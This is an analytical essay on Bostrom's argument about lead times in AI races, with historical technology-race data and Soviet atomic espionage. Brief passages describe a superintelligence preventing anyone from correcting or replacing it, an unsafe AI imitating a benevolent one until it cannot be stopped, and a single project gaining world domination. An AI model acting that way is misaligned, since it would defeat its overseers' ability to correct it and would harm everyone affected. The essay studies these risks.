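# Lead times between competing technology projects in Bostrom's analysis of AI races

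## The question Bostrom asked and why the lead matters for safety

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether one AI project could get so far ahead of its rivals that it would end up dominating the world. A project's lead is the time between when it reaches a milestone and when its nearest rival does. To get a rough idea of how large a lead the top AI project might have, Bostrom compared when the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries first built nuclear bombs, long-range missiles and satellite launchers. The leads ranged from about a month to five years.

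The length of a project's lead also affects whether it can make its AI system safe and still finish first. As a hypothetical example, suppose a project could build a very powerful system in 24 months but would need another nine to make it safe. If a rival six months behind skips the safety work, the rival finishes in month 30 and the careful project in month 33, so the system without the safety work arrives first. With a lead of a year, the careful project would finish three months before its rival.

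### The vocabulary

The frontrunner is the project closest to a given technology, and the follower is the next closest. Catch-up time, which differs slightly from the lead, is how long the follower would need to reach the frontrunner's present level if the frontrunner stopped. A follower that can copy published designs might need four months to make progress that took the frontrunner a year. Diffusion, the spread of ideas, designs and know-how from the frontrunner to others, is one reason the two measures differ.

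In Bostrom's analysis, takeoff begins when an AI system matches a representative adult who has the information sources and tools of a developed country. It ends at strong superintelligence, a level vastly above the combined intellect of humanity. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, long enough to try different approaches in sequence, train experts and negotiate treaties. A moderate takeoff lasts months or years, so people could respond with existing political and technical systems but would not have time to build new ones. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days according to Chapter 4 of his book, or hours to weeks according to Chapter 5, so nearly everything depends on what people prepared beforehand. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one.

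Takeoff speed also determines when a project can do safety work. A project cannot fit nine months of that work into a takeoff that lasts a week, so it would have to finish all of it beforehand. In a moderate takeoff, it might do some of the work during the takeoff if it were willing to hold its system at one level of capability meanwhile.

During takeoff, a system may reach the crossover, the point after which it does most of the work of improving itself. Bostrom expects very rapid growth from there under a fairly wide range of assumptions, so a lead of a few months could become an enormous gap in ability. A project that got far enough ahead would have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination.

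Bostrom's "control problem" is how to make a superintelligent AI do what its makers intend. Bostrom thinks people will get only one chance to solve it, because a superintelligence with the wrong goals would stop anyone from replacing it or changing those goals. The book begins with an unfinished fable in which a flock of sparrows decides to find an owl's egg, raise the owl as a helper, and work out how to tame it afterwards. Two or three sparrows stay behind to study taming. They find it very hard without an owl to practise on, and they worry that the flock will return with an egg before they have an answer.

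An older term for the goal is Friendly AI, coined by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues used it in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010) for AI whose benevolent motivations stay reliably stable as it improves itself. Researchers have mostly said "AI alignment" instead since around 2015, according to the entry *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* on the discussion site LessWrong.

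### The early claim that safe AI takes longer

The idea that a safe AI would take longer to build than an unsafe one circulated well before Bostrom's book. Much of the groundwork is in Yudkowsky's (2008) chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, which appeared in a volume that Bostrom co-edited. Yudkowsky argued that nobody could invent Friendliness when it was needed and add it to a finished design. He feared that mature, powerful techniques would be good enough to build AI but useless for Friendly AI unless researchers redid decades of work. More computing power would lower the skill needed to build an AI but would not help anyone make it Friendly, so cheaper hardware would shorten only the unsafe route. He added that people able to do the safety work would first need years of full-time training, citing the rule of thumb that outstanding work in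 any field takes at least ten years of effort.

If all that is right, a careful project starts the race at a disadvantage. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, a blog post of 30 September 2008, Yudkowsky (2008) described other AI developers arguing that if they delayed to work on safety, projects that cared nothing about it would beat them. He had once said similar things. His reply was mainly about psychology. Developers could vividly imagine a rival beating them, but could not imagine as vividly that their own mistake might kill everyone. Being the best project available would not help either, because a project is no less dangerous when its competitors are worse.

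The plainest early wording of the claim came from a critic in the comments under the post. Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, wrote that solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful general AI, so a team that insisted on solving it first was unlikely to be first. Yudkowsky replied that the Friendly AI problem is the AI problem with large parts of the solution space ruled out as unstable. Legg answered that his point still held, because a small group working on a harder version of the problem with fewer available methods would probably not win, and its work would then be unlikely to affect the future. Although they disagreed about what to do, they largely agreed that solving Friendliness first would take longer.

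Vladimir Nesov, also commenting in the thread, thought it made no sense for a project to drop safety work to finish sooner, because it would only reach a bad outcome faster. Carl Shulman, who later gave Bostrom detailed comments on the book, wrote that cutting some precautions to beat an even more reckless rival could be sound reasoning, but thought people go wrong when they apply it in a biased way. About two years later, a commenter called Kingreaper suggested that a careful team might not need to win. If it finished the safety work about when someone else finished a powerful AI, the two might be able to combine their results.

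By 2010 the worry had become an argument for cooperation between countries. Yudkowsky and colleagues listed, among the things worth working on, ways to avoid an AI arms race won by whoever most readily gives up safety for speed. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, Yudkowsky (2017) later argued that making artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe requires extra code and testing, and that a careful team cannot always take the fastest approach.

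### The lead against the delay

Let D be the safety delay, the extra months a project needs to make its AI safe, and let L be the frontrunner's lead in months.

1. A safe system takes D months longer to build than the same system without the safety work.
2. The frontrunner would finish L months before the follower if neither did any safety work.
3. The follower skips the safety work.
4. The frontrunner can spend its lead, which means slowing or pausing for safety while still staying ahead, or it can skip the work too.

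If the frontrunner could finish an unsafe system at time T, it would finish a safe one at T + D, and the follower would finish at T + L. The safe system therefore comes first only if L is greater than D and the leader chooses to use the lead for safety. T cancels out, so the comparison is the same whether powerful AI is three years away or thirty, except that a longer wait gives people more time to do safety work in advance, which reduces D. That is a good part of why Yudkowsky wanted researchers to start early.

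The third premise is a worst case. If a follower spends d months on safety work, it finishes at T + L + d, and the frontrunner needs only L > D − d. A law or agreement that forced followers to take precautions would therefore help a careful leader even if its lead stayed the same. If the second-place project is as careful as the first, the relevant lead is over the nearest project that would cut corners, which could be far behind.

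Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, questioned whether D is large, or even positive, in a comment that Katja Grace included in *Superintelligence 28* (2015), part of a weekly online reading group on Bostrom's book. He found it unclear that safety and capability were separate things that a developer has to trade off. Customers might reward ethical companies, and AI that works closely with people over long periods might have to be safe to be useful at all. On that view, much of the safety work is part of building a good product, and D shrinks towards zero. This seems right for failures that customers can see. It is less convincing for the failures Yudkowsky had in mind, because an unsafe system might imitate a benevolent one until it was too powerful to stop.

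Yudkowsky and Nate Soares now hold something close to the opposite view, that D is longer than any lead anyone could have. On the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they give today's researchers almost no chance of making a superintelligence safe, and conclude that it does not matter whether well-meaning people win the race. If they are right, comparing L with D is pointless, and only stopping would help.

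The argument also assumes that finishing first is enough, which is missing from the list. In the example with the one-year lead, the careful project finishes three months before its careless rival. Those three months help only if the safe system can prevent the unsafe one from doing catastrophic harm. Yudkowsky called the favourable case a first-mover effect, in which the outcome depends mainly on whichever mind first crosses some threshold of intelligence. Somebody then has to get Friendly AI right once, before anyone else builds AI to a lower standard. If there is no such effect, and any single careless project could still cause a global catastrophe later, winning the race would only postpone the problem. So L > D is necessary, but it is sufficient only when the margin L − D is long enough for the winner to prevent such a catastrophe. Bostrom's historical gaps are relevant here because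 he uses them to judge whether a leading project could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

### What Bostrom supplies in Chapters 5 and 14

Bostrom's evidence on lead times is in Chapter 5 (pages 78 to 83), where he asks whether the transition to superintelligence would leave one dominant power or several. The answer depends partly on takeoff speed. If takeoff lasts days, the first project will almost certainly finish before any other begins. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. If it lasts months or years, either could happen. Applying this reasoning requires knowing how far apart rival projects usually are, so Bostrom looks at twentieth-century technology races and concludes that gaps of a few months to a few years are typical.

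In Chapter 5, Bostrom compares the lead with the length of the takeoff, and a longer lead makes it more likely that one project can dictate the future. The safety argument depends on how the lead compares with the time safety work takes, since a longer lead gives a careful leader more room to be careful. A lead long enough to protect safety could therefore also let a single project take over, so anyone who hopes for one has to care a good deal about who is ahead.

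In Chapter 14 (pages 246 to 249), Bostrom discusses how a race to build AI could affect safety. Several projects may be close to building AI, with large benefits for whichever gets there first. According to Grace's summary in *Superintelligence 28*, this may create a race dynamic in which every project gives up some safety for a better chance of winning. Bostrom illustrates this with a simple model of competing teams.

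The remedy Bostrom discusses there is collaboration, not a bigger lead. Projects that work together could invest more in safety and share what they learn about it. They would also move more slowly, which allows more considered responses, and would do less damage through conflict over who wins. Bostrom sees a reason to start collaborating early, while nobody knows who stands to gain most, but also an obstacle, since few people think the project important at that stage. Under the premises, collaboration removes the careless follower, so no particular L is needed.

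Bostrom gives no figure for D in either passage and does not compare the historical gaps with one. The two chapters together do not quite allow that comparison, because they use different units. Chapter 5 gives the gaps in months, while the model in Chapter 14 treats precautions as a penalty on a team's performance. Converting that penalty into a delay requires knowing how fast performance is growing at the time. The same penalty could delay a project by years when progress is slow and by days just after the crossover.

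## The six races and the gaps Bostrom took from them

Bostrom's estimate that rivals usually finish a few months to a few years apart comes from a box in Chapter 5 (pages 80 to 82) about six technologies. They are the fission (atomic) bomb, the far more powerful fusion (hydrogen) bomb, satellite launch, human spaceflight, the intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and the MIRV, a system that lets one missile carry several warheads and aim them at different targets. Bostrom gives the year in which each of ten countries first had each technology. The United States and the Soviet Union took the first two places every time, so the gap between frontrunner and follower depends only on their dates.

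| Technology | United States | Soviet Union | First | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 1945 | 1949 | United States | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | 1952 | 1953 | United States | 36 |
| Satellite launch | 1958 | 1957 | Soviet Union | 4 |
| Human launch | 1961 | 1961 | Soviet Union | 1 |
| ICBM | 1959 | 1960 | United States | 4 |
| MIRV | 1970 | 1975 | United States | 60 |

The years come from Bostrom's table. The months come from his text, where he calls the month figures very approximate. He concluded that the gaps were longer than a fast takeoff but shorter than a slow one.

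The longest gap is five years, so all six are clearly shorter than a slow takeoff, which lasts decades. The comparison with a fast takeoff is less certain, because only 23 days separated the flights of the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin on 12 April 1961 and the American astronaut Alan Shepard on 5 May. If a fast takeoff lasts days, a follower 23 days behind would start after the leader had finished. If it can last weeks, the follower might start before then.

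### Silk, porcelain and the claim that gaps have narrowed

Bostrom compares the six races with a much longer history in which, he thinks, gaps between leaders and followers have narrowed as knowledge spread faster. His first example is silk. People in China may have begun making it around 3000 BC, and revealing the technique or exporting silkworms or their eggs was punishable by death. The Romans paid high prices for silk cloth but never learned to make it. According to one story, a Japanese expedition around AD 300 captured some eggs and four young Chinese girls and forced the girls to reveal the method, though Bostrom suspects the story is too good to be true. Byzantium began producing silk in 522.

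On those dates the nearest follower was about 3,300 years behind. Bostrom also cites a genetic study that dates silkworm domestication to about 4,100 years ago, which would cut the lag to roughly 2,400 years. Chinese potters were making porcelain by about AD 600, and Europeans mastered it only in the eighteenth century, more than a thousand years later. Farming took thousands of years to spread around the world, industry took hundreds, and information technology took decades.

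The general direction seems right, but this kind of lag differs from a lead in a race, because Rome had no silk project trailing China's by a few years. The spread of an industry across continents also depends on more than secrecy. According to *The Silk Cycle in China and its Migration*, growers could move mulberry leaves, the silkworm's food, only a few miles, so silkworms had to be raised near mulberry trees. Bostrom makes a similar point about wheeled vehicles, which reached the Americas only after Columbus. People there already put wheels on toys, but they probably had no good animals to pull a cart.

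Having a technology is also different from being able to make it. The World Intellectual Property Organization's *Global trends of technological knowledge diffusion* reports that technology spreads over long distances more easily once it is part of ready-to-use goods, and that not all know-how takes that form. Silk cloth reached Rome centuries before silkworms reached Byzantium. The spread of information technology within decades is therefore good evidence of how soon people had computers, but weaker evidence of how soon a second country could build the best ones.

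The twentieth-century cases do not settle the matter either. Ordered by when the leader succeeded, the gaps are 49, 36, 4, 4, 1 and 60 months. They shrink or hold steady through 1961, but the most recent race has the longest gap.

Bostrom expects globalisation and better surveillance to shorten gaps further, but only down to some minimum. Some projects will always have better staff or happen on better ideas, and a rival that can watch the leader closely may still need many months to switch to a superior approach. Readers disagreed about this delay in the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading group's post on this chapter. A commenter called Larks asked why switching should take months if the rival had the leader's code and could run it. Another reader pointed out that Bostrom never supposes access to the code. Years later Daniel Filan added that a rival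 might take a while to accept that its own approach would lose, which would apply even if it had a perfect copy of the code, and that the code might depend on hardware the rival did not have.

### How the choice of milestone changes the gap

The length of a lead depends on which achievements count as the same milestone, and Bostrom concedes in an endnote that the gap is "often somewhat arbitrary" for this reason. The table below compares his figures with the gaps that other reasonable milestones would give.

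| Technology | Milestone | United States | Soviet Union | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | First test | 16 July 1945 | 29 August 1949 | 49 months, US first |
| Fusion bomb | First two-stage test | 1 November 1952 | 22 November 1955 | 36 months, US first |
| Fusion bomb | First test with some fusion | May 1951 | 12 August 1953 | 27 months, US first |
| Fusion bomb | First two-stage bomb dropped from an aircraft | May 1956 | 22 November 1955 | 6 months, Soviets first |
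| Satellite | First in orbit | 31 January 1958 | 4 October 1957 | 4 months, Soviets first |
| Human launch | First person in space | 5 May 1961 | 12 April 1961 | 23 days, Soviets first |
| Human launch | First person in orbit | 20 February 1962 | 12 April 1961 | 10 months, Soviets first |
| Human launch | First flight of a full day | May 1963 | August 1961 | 21 months, Soviets first |
| ICBM | First long-range test flight | 28 November 1958 | 21 August 1957 | 15 months, Soviets first |
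| ICBM | Accepted for service | 1 September 1959 | 20 January 1960 | 4 to 5 months, US first |
| ICBM | First missiles on alert | 31 October 1959 | 15 December 1959 | 6 weeks, US first |
| MIRV | First deployment | 1970 | 1975 | 60 months, US first |

The fission bomb tests are the easiest to compare, because the first Soviet bomb was roughly a copy of an American one. The satellite launches are almost as easy, because an object is either in orbit or it is not. The launches did not demonstrate the same lifting power, however, since Sputnik 1 weighed about 84 kilograms and the first American satellite, Explorer 1, about 14.

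**The fusion bomb.** The years in Bostrom's table give a gap of about one year, but his text gives 36 months. The explanation is in another endnote. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested RDS-6, a device with layers of fusion fuel and uranium around a fission core. Some of its energy came from fusion, but its designers could not scale it up to the megaton range. RDS-37, tested in November 1955, was a two-stage bomb, in which X-rays from a fission explosion compress a separate fusion stage. Bostrom calls it the first "true" Soviet fusion bomb because most of its power came from fusion. He evidently counted the 36 months from Ivy Mike, the American two-stage test of 1 November 1952, to RDS-37, but left the 1953 test in the table.

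The 36-month gap is the better choice because the two-stage design made bombs of many megatons practical. Using the 1953 date for the Soviet Union would give a gap of nine months, but the United States had already tested devices with a small amount of fusion in May 1951. If a device of that kind counts for the Soviet Union, it should count for the United States too, and the gap becomes 27 months.

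Even so, Ivy Mike weighed 82 tons and no aircraft could have delivered it, while RDS-37 fell from a bomber. The United States did not drop a two-stage bomb in a test until May 1956. The Soviet Union was therefore ahead in air-dropped tests, although the Americans were already stockpiling hydrogen bombs.

**Human launch.** Shepard's flight lasted about 15 minutes and went up into space and back down. Gagarin had gone once around the Earth, which takes a much faster rocket. John Glenn became the first American to orbit the Earth ten months after Gagarin. Bostrom's one-month gap is correct for putting a person in space, but it makes the Americans look closer than they were. They were 21 months behind on flights lasting a full day.

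**The ICBM.** The choice of milestone changes who was ahead in this race. Bostrom counts only deployed systems with a range of more than 5,000 kilometres. His four-month gap fits the dates when each side took its missile into service. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The 6555th, Chapter III, Section 5*, part of a history of an American missile-testing unit, the US Air Force accepted its Atlas missile on 1 September 1959, and the head of Strategic Air Command declared it operational about a week later. The Soviet Union accepted its R-7 in January 1960.

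The dates for missiles on alert are closer together. The Air Force historian Troy Hallsell, in *The ICBM turns 60*, gives 31 October 1959 for the first Atlas, and the first Soviet unit followed on 15 December. The US military's European Command dates the R-7's entry into service to 9 February 1959, which would put the Soviets ahead of the Atlas, but that is hard to reconcile with a Soviet test programme that ran until the end of December.

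The Soviet Union had a clear lead in test flights. An R-7 flew 6,000 kilometres on 21 August 1957, and the American Atlas did not complete a full-range flight until 28 November 1958. But the R-7's dummy warhead broke up in the upper atmosphere, and the same thing happened on the next flight two weeks later. In 1957 the Soviet Union therefore had a rocket with intercontinental range but had not yet shown that it could deliver a bomb.

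If the milestone is a force large enough to matter in a war, the United States led by much more than four months. An R-7 took almost 20 hours to prepare and could not stay on alert for more than a day, and the Soviets cut a planned fifty launch sites to six. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) quotes Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on American nuclear war plans, on a 1961 intelligence estimate that the Soviets had four ICBMs, all at one site, against about forty American ones. The Soviet Union did not deploy ICBMs in large numbers until the later R-16, and it had more than 200 of those by 1965. The "1960" in Bostrom's table therefore marks the arrival of a token force.

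Bostrom's 60-month gap for the MIRV is exactly the difference between the two years in the table, so he probably did not work from precise dates. The figure is still about right. American missiles first flew with MIRVs in August 1968, and the US defence secretary announced in August 1973 that the Soviet Union had tested some. The gap between first tests may be a few months shorter, since the announcement came after the Soviet tests.

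### What the figures can support

Three of Bostrom's six gaps are four months or less, and the other three are three years or more. The median is 20 months and the mean is almost 26 months, but no gap is close to either figure, so neither represents a typical lead.

The median also depends heavily on the choice of milestones, none of which is unreasonable. Using the shortest gap in the second table for each technology, regardless of who was ahead, gives a median of about five months. Using the longest gives about 28 months.

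The broad range depends less on which milestone one picks, since every gap in the second table lies between about three weeks and five years. That is enough for Bostrom's purpose in Chapter 5, where he needs only to compare leads with very short and very long takeoffs. It is much less useful for deciding whether a leader has time for safety work, because a nine-month safety delay would fit easily within some of these leads and exceed others.

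Even the range of these six gaps may not contain the AI lead. If the race to build powerful AI were drawn from the same distribution as these six, which is a generous assumption, its gap would be equally likely to take any of the seven places in a ranking from shortest to longest. It would fall outside the range of the other six if it were the shortest or the longest, so there would be a two in seven chance, about 29 percent, that the AI lead was shorter than a month or longer than five years.

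### Six cases from one rivalry

The six races are a small sample, and they were not independent. The same two countries ran all of them within about thirty years, as part of a single rivalry. The technologies also built on one another. The R-7, the first Soviet ICBM, had a warhead that used the design of RDS-37. A modified R-7 put Sputnik into orbit, and a rocket from the same family carried Gagarin. On the American side, an Atlas put Glenn in orbit.

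The three short gaps all come from the rocket races of 1957 to 1961, which may be one close race that Bostrom counted three times. If they count as one case with a gap of four months, the list becomes 4, 36, 49 and 60, and the median rises from 20 months to 42.5. The new median is no more trustworthy than the old one, since it comes from only four numbers, but on this count every lead outside the rocket race lasted at least three years.

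The short rocket gaps may also reflect the two sides' goals. In *Emerging Technologies, Prestige Motivations and the Dynamics of International Competition*, the political scientist Joslyn Barnhart (2022) argues that the Space Race was a race for prestige, in which a state wants others to see it as superior, and that scholars often mistake it for an extension of the military competition. A state in such a race looks for achievements that few others can match, that draw attention and that ordinary people can understand. A secret achievement might improve its security but not its prestige. At the height of the race, American leaders took it seriously enough to spend more than 4 percent of the federal budget on space and technology.

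If Barnhart is right, the gaps in spaceflight partly measure how quickly a state could stage an impressive public event. Shepard's short flight suited that purpose, even though the United States was still months away from putting anyone in orbit. A race for military power gives each side more reason to care about what the technology can do, and to hide it. In the comments on the reading group's post, diegocaleiro similarly compared space projects to a peacock's tail and argued that bombs and other military technology should count for more as a guide to AI. Dropping the two spaceflight races leaves the same four gaps as before.

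Bostrom chose these technologies because the superpowers considered them strategically important, for military or symbolic reasons. That choice is sensible if governments come to see AI the same way, but it means the figures describe only technologies that countries raced to develop. *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an Astral Codex Ten post about the fear of losing an AI race to China, uses electricity as a contrasting example. Thomas Edison may have "won" and he grew rich, but the balance of power did not change, and every developed country now has electricity. The gap between the first and second country would hardly matter for a technology like that.

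In a guest section of the reading group's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that new technologies usually spread through the whole world or, in wartime, at least through a coalition. A small group with an invention normally gains more by selling or leasing it, because the invention is worth more when more people use it. So anyone who thinks AI will give one project a decisive advantage has to explain why AI is unusual. The six races can't explain this, because Bostrom chose them for their strategic importance.

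The selection also leaves out races that the follower never finished. The Soviet Union tried to put a person on the Moon but gave up after the Americans landed in 1969. That gap has no end date, so it cannot be listed in months, but it is surely relevant to how far ahead a leader can get. Including it would lengthen the longest lead. Bostrom left out radar because he could not find exact figures, though at least two countries used it within a couple of years of its introduction. Including it would probably add a gap in the middle of the range, where the list has none.

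### The number of competitors

Having only two serious competitors also tends to widen the gap. In an endnote, Bostrom supposes that the projects' times are normally distributed. With more projects, the first two are likely to finish closer together, although the expected gap shrinks slowly. He does not give figures, but they follow from his assumption. The average gap between first and second is about 1.13 standard deviations with two projects, 0.85 with three, 0.67 with five and 0.54 with ten. So if two equally matched projects would finish 20 months apart on average, the first two of five would finish about 12 months apart, and the first two of ten a little under 10.

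The model assumes that all the projects are equally good and that their luck is independent, and neither is likely to be quite true. Adding eight weak competitors to two strong ones would barely change the expected lead. Bostrom thinks a strategic technology usually attracts only a handful of serious competitors, and in the model, going from two to a handful would cut the expected lead by roughly a quarter to two fifths.

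Bostrom's table also includes the dates on which other countries caught up. Britain was the third country to build a fission bomb, seven years after the United States, and the third to build a fusion bomb, five years after the leader. France was third to launch a satellite, eight years after the first, and China was third to launch a person into space, 42 years after the first. Britain was also third to have long-range missiles and MIRVs, nine years behind the leader in each case, although it bought its first long-range missiles from the United States.

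In all six races, the leader was at least five years ahead of the third country, even where it was only weeks ahead of the second. If the first two had agreed to move slowly together, they would have had years before anyone else caught up. Some other countries might have tried harder if the superpowers had slowed down, so these gaps probably overstate the time available. They still suggest that an agreement with one close rival can be worth more than any lead over that rival.

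### No computing race

All six races in Bostrom's table were for weapons or rockets, which took large factories, special materials and years of testing. None was in computing. Bostrom thought mathematical inventions such as public-key cryptography might be closer to AI, because they need no new physical infrastructure. He also thought large software projects might be a better comparison, but found it hard to give clear examples of the lag between them. Developers usually release software in small steps, and competing programs often do different things, so there may be no single date on which one catches up with another.

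That difficulty is a worse form of the milestone problem. An ICBM has a first flight and a date of entry into service, even if the leading country depends on which date is used. A program that improves every few weeks may be ahead of its rival at one task and behind at another, with no launch to determine which one leads.

AI's physical requirements are closer to those of the six technologies than they were when Bostrom wrote. In 2014 he could say that AI research needed only a personal computer. Training the most capable models now takes large data centres full of specialised chips, so a follower may have to build or buy expensive equipment before it can catch up, as the Soviet Union had to do for its bomb. The six races may therefore be a better guide to the delay from acquiring equipment than Bostrom expected, though they are still a poor guide to how quickly a rival can copy an algorithm.

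In her 2014 post, Grace asked readers how useful bombs and space projects were for picturing AI. She also listed the gaps between modern software projects, and what determines them, as topics for further research.

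## Why followers caught up when they did

A lead has two parts. The follower may begin serious work later than the frontrunner, and it may then take a longer or shorter time to finish. If the frontrunner starts at time S₁ and needs B₁ months, and the follower starts at S₂ and needs B₂ months, the lead is

L = (S₂ − S₁) + (B₂ − B₁).

News of a rival's success can lead a follower to start sooner, and stolen designs can shorten its building time. The relative importance of start date and building time varies widely across Bostrom's examples, so similar gaps can have quite different causes.

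### What helps a follower and what holds it back

On pages 79 to 82 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discusses why followers catch up, beginning with imitation. If followers can easily copy the frontrunner's ideas, they need less effort to make the same progress. Bostrom compares this to a headwind for the frontrunner. A government might also tax a leading company heavily, seize it, or break it up under antitrust law.

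Bostrom thinks a follower can fall too far behind to absorb the leader's advances. The leader may have moved to a new technical platform, making its later discoveries useless to projects still on the old one. It may also be strong enough to stop its own leaks or sabotage its rivals. Imitation should therefore help a follower most when it is already close to the leader.

Followers can also speed up without copying details. Seeing that something can be done encourages them to develop it independently, and fear of falling behind makes them work harder.

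Bostrom also thought a frontrunner run by an AI might leak less information than one run by people. An AI's parts need not have preferences of their own, so a rival would have no disgruntled employee to hire or bribe. Others expect trade and technology theft to keep several AI projects close together, a common view that AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* paraphrases and then disputes. The Soviet atomic bomb is a good test of how much theft can help a follower, because Soviet spies stole about as much as anyone could hope to.

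### The Soviet atomic bomb

Soviet physicists were working on nuclear weapons before the United States had nuclear secrets to steal. A RAND Corporation study described in Time's *Russian Manhattan Project* found that Soviet nuclear physics in 1939 and 1940 was as advanced as any country's. In those years Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, two physicists in Leningrad, worked out the conditions for a self-sustaining chain reaction in uranium, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split others.

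According to the historian David Holloway in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the Soviet physicists calculated in an unpublished 1941 paper that a bomb would need about ten kilograms of fissile material. They had started from a journal article by Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Britain, who had secretly used the same method with Otto Frisch to reach a similar conclusion. Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, and the Soviet work mostly stopped.

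This background let the Soviet Union use what its spies sent, so in Bostrom's terms it was still in the slipstream. The philosopher Toby Ord gives an example in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022). Soviet physicists had considered only reactors with the uranium spread evenly through the material that slows the neutrons, and in 1940 they concluded that such a reactor would need enriched uranium, which they could not make. In 1943 spies reported that the Americans and British were designing reactors for natural uranium. The Soviet team then looked at uneven arrangements and almost immediately found the one that works, lumps of uranium in a regular lattice.

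The other example is plutonium, an artificial element that can replace uranium in a bomb. In 1940, American scientists published the discovery of neptunium, which decays into plutonium. According to Ord, Soviet scientists overlooked the article until 1943, when espionage alerted them to plutonium and they went back and read it. Although the article was public, it had little effect for three years because Soviet scientists did not know why it mattered.

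Soviet spies had their first big success in autumn 1941, when John Cairncross, a British civil servant, passed on a summary of the MAUD report, a secret British study which concluded that a bomb was feasible. Their most valuable source was Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who worked at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, from 1944 to 1946. By October 1945 he had supplied very detailed information on the plutonium bomb. By one Soviet estimate, the stolen material came to 10,000 typewritten pages.

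Historians are still finding out who sent it. Oscar Seborer, an engineer, also passed bomb design information from Los Alamos, and his role stayed hidden for 70 years, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Project* (2019). (The Manhattan Project was the American wartime programme to build the bomb.)

The Soviet government was slow to act on this intelligence. Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's secret police chief, suspected that the British material was disinformation, and the German army was approaching Moscow. Igor Kurchatov, who would lead the Soviet project, first saw the MAUD report about a year after it arrived. Stalin approved a small research effort in September 1942. In May 1945, when Fuchs was already reporting from Los Alamos, Beria and Kurchatov asked for only about 400 more people for the main laboratory, including support staff.

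Two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, Stalin responded with a decree that made the Soviet bomb a crash programme, and in January 1946 he told Kurchatov to spare no expense. Ord explains that Hiroshima mattered so much because it proved that the spending would produce a weapon. Until then, nobody had known whether a bomb would take a few years or several decades, and a government that spent too little would lose its money and still have no weapon.

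The United States fully committed to its project in September 1942, when General Leslie Groves became its military head and it received top priority for supplies. If we count the American project from that date and the Soviet project from Stalin's decree, the 49-month lead divides as follows.

| | United States | Soviet Union | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of full-scale work | September 1942 | August 1945 | 35 months |
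| Time from then to first test | 34 months | 48 months | 14 months |
| First test | July 1945 | August 1949 | 49 months |

The starting dates are a little arbitrary, since both countries had small programmes earlier. In 1943 the Soviet programme had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff. But with any reasonable choice of dates, most of the American lead came from committing sooner.

The 48 months are surprising because the Soviet Union had the American design and still took more than a year longer than the Americans, who had to invent it.

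The Soviet Union took as long as it did to build an atomic bomb in large part because it had to find and mine its uranium while rebuilding from a war that had killed 26 or 27 million of its people. The Americans had ore from the Belgian Congo, but in August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get enough. A graphite reactor needed about 50 tonnes of uranium, and in 1943 the whole country had only a couple of tonnes.

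Khariton and a colleague found a hundred tons of uranium oxide in Germany in 1945, which Kurchatov said saved a year on the first experimental reactor. The Americans had tried to keep uranium from the Soviets by bombing a German plant that made uranium metal and removing about 1,000 tons of oxide from territory due to become part of the Soviet occupation zone. The Soviet uranium shortage eased after 1946, when prospectors found large deposits in eastern Germany. Ore also came from Czechoslovakia and from Central Asia, where prisoners worked the mines, according to The New York Review of Books.

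According to official figures, the Soviet project employed more than 600,000 people in 1951, about half of them prospecting for uranium or mining it. The Manhattan Project had employed about 125,000 at its peak. Even with the ore, problems with making plutonium closed the first reactor for a year, and the Soviet Union had no highly enriched uranium until 1951. The first Soviet test shocked Americans by coming so early, but it was well behind schedule, since Kurchatov had originally promised a bomb in 1947.

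Ord puts the usual estimate of the time espionage saved the Soviet Union at one to two years. Carnegie Corporation (1995) reports Holloway's view that stolen secrets saved months or even years. Adding one to two years to the actual gap of about four years gives a lead of about five to six years without spies. According to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, physicists who weighed other countries' incentives, talent, technology, starting points and uranium predicted in 1946 that a rival bomb was five years away, in about 1951. The Soviet bomb came in 1949, two years earlier than predicted, which is roughly the time espionage may have saved.

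The historian Richard Rhodes estimates that intelligence saved the Soviet bomb project two years. Ord says this rests mainly on the Soviet Union learning about plutonium in March 1943 rather than August 1945. The estimate may be a little high, because for most of that time the Soviet project was a small laboratory with hardly any uranium and could do little with the idea. Holloway thinks Soviet scientists could have built a bomb without the intelligence, only more slowly.

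The Americans also gave some information away in the Smyth Report, a public account of the project released on 12 August 1945. It covered reactors, plutonium and uranium separation but left out how to detonate a plutonium bomb. Groves wanted a clear line between what scientists could discuss and what they could be imprisoned for revealing. According to Nuclear Secrecy Blog, some critics objected even then that the general overview was the useful part, since anyone building a bomb would discover the details along the way.

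The Soviet Union quickly translated the report, but it already knew most of the contents from its spies. Ord describes one valuable exception. The first edition contained a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which by-products of the reaction absorb neutrons and can stall the reactor, and the editors cut it from the next edition. Soviet readers compared the two editions line by line and learned from the deletion that the problem was important.

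Even if an AI project matched the security at Los Alamos, Ord expects its key ideas to leak within about two months to two years. Rivals would then be just behind, and the leader would have almost no time to spend on safety. He therefore wants safety research to go on alongside work on making AI more capable. He concedes that Soviet spying may have been unusually successful, because many of the spies were communists who believed in the cause and the Soviet Union was an American ally for most of the war.

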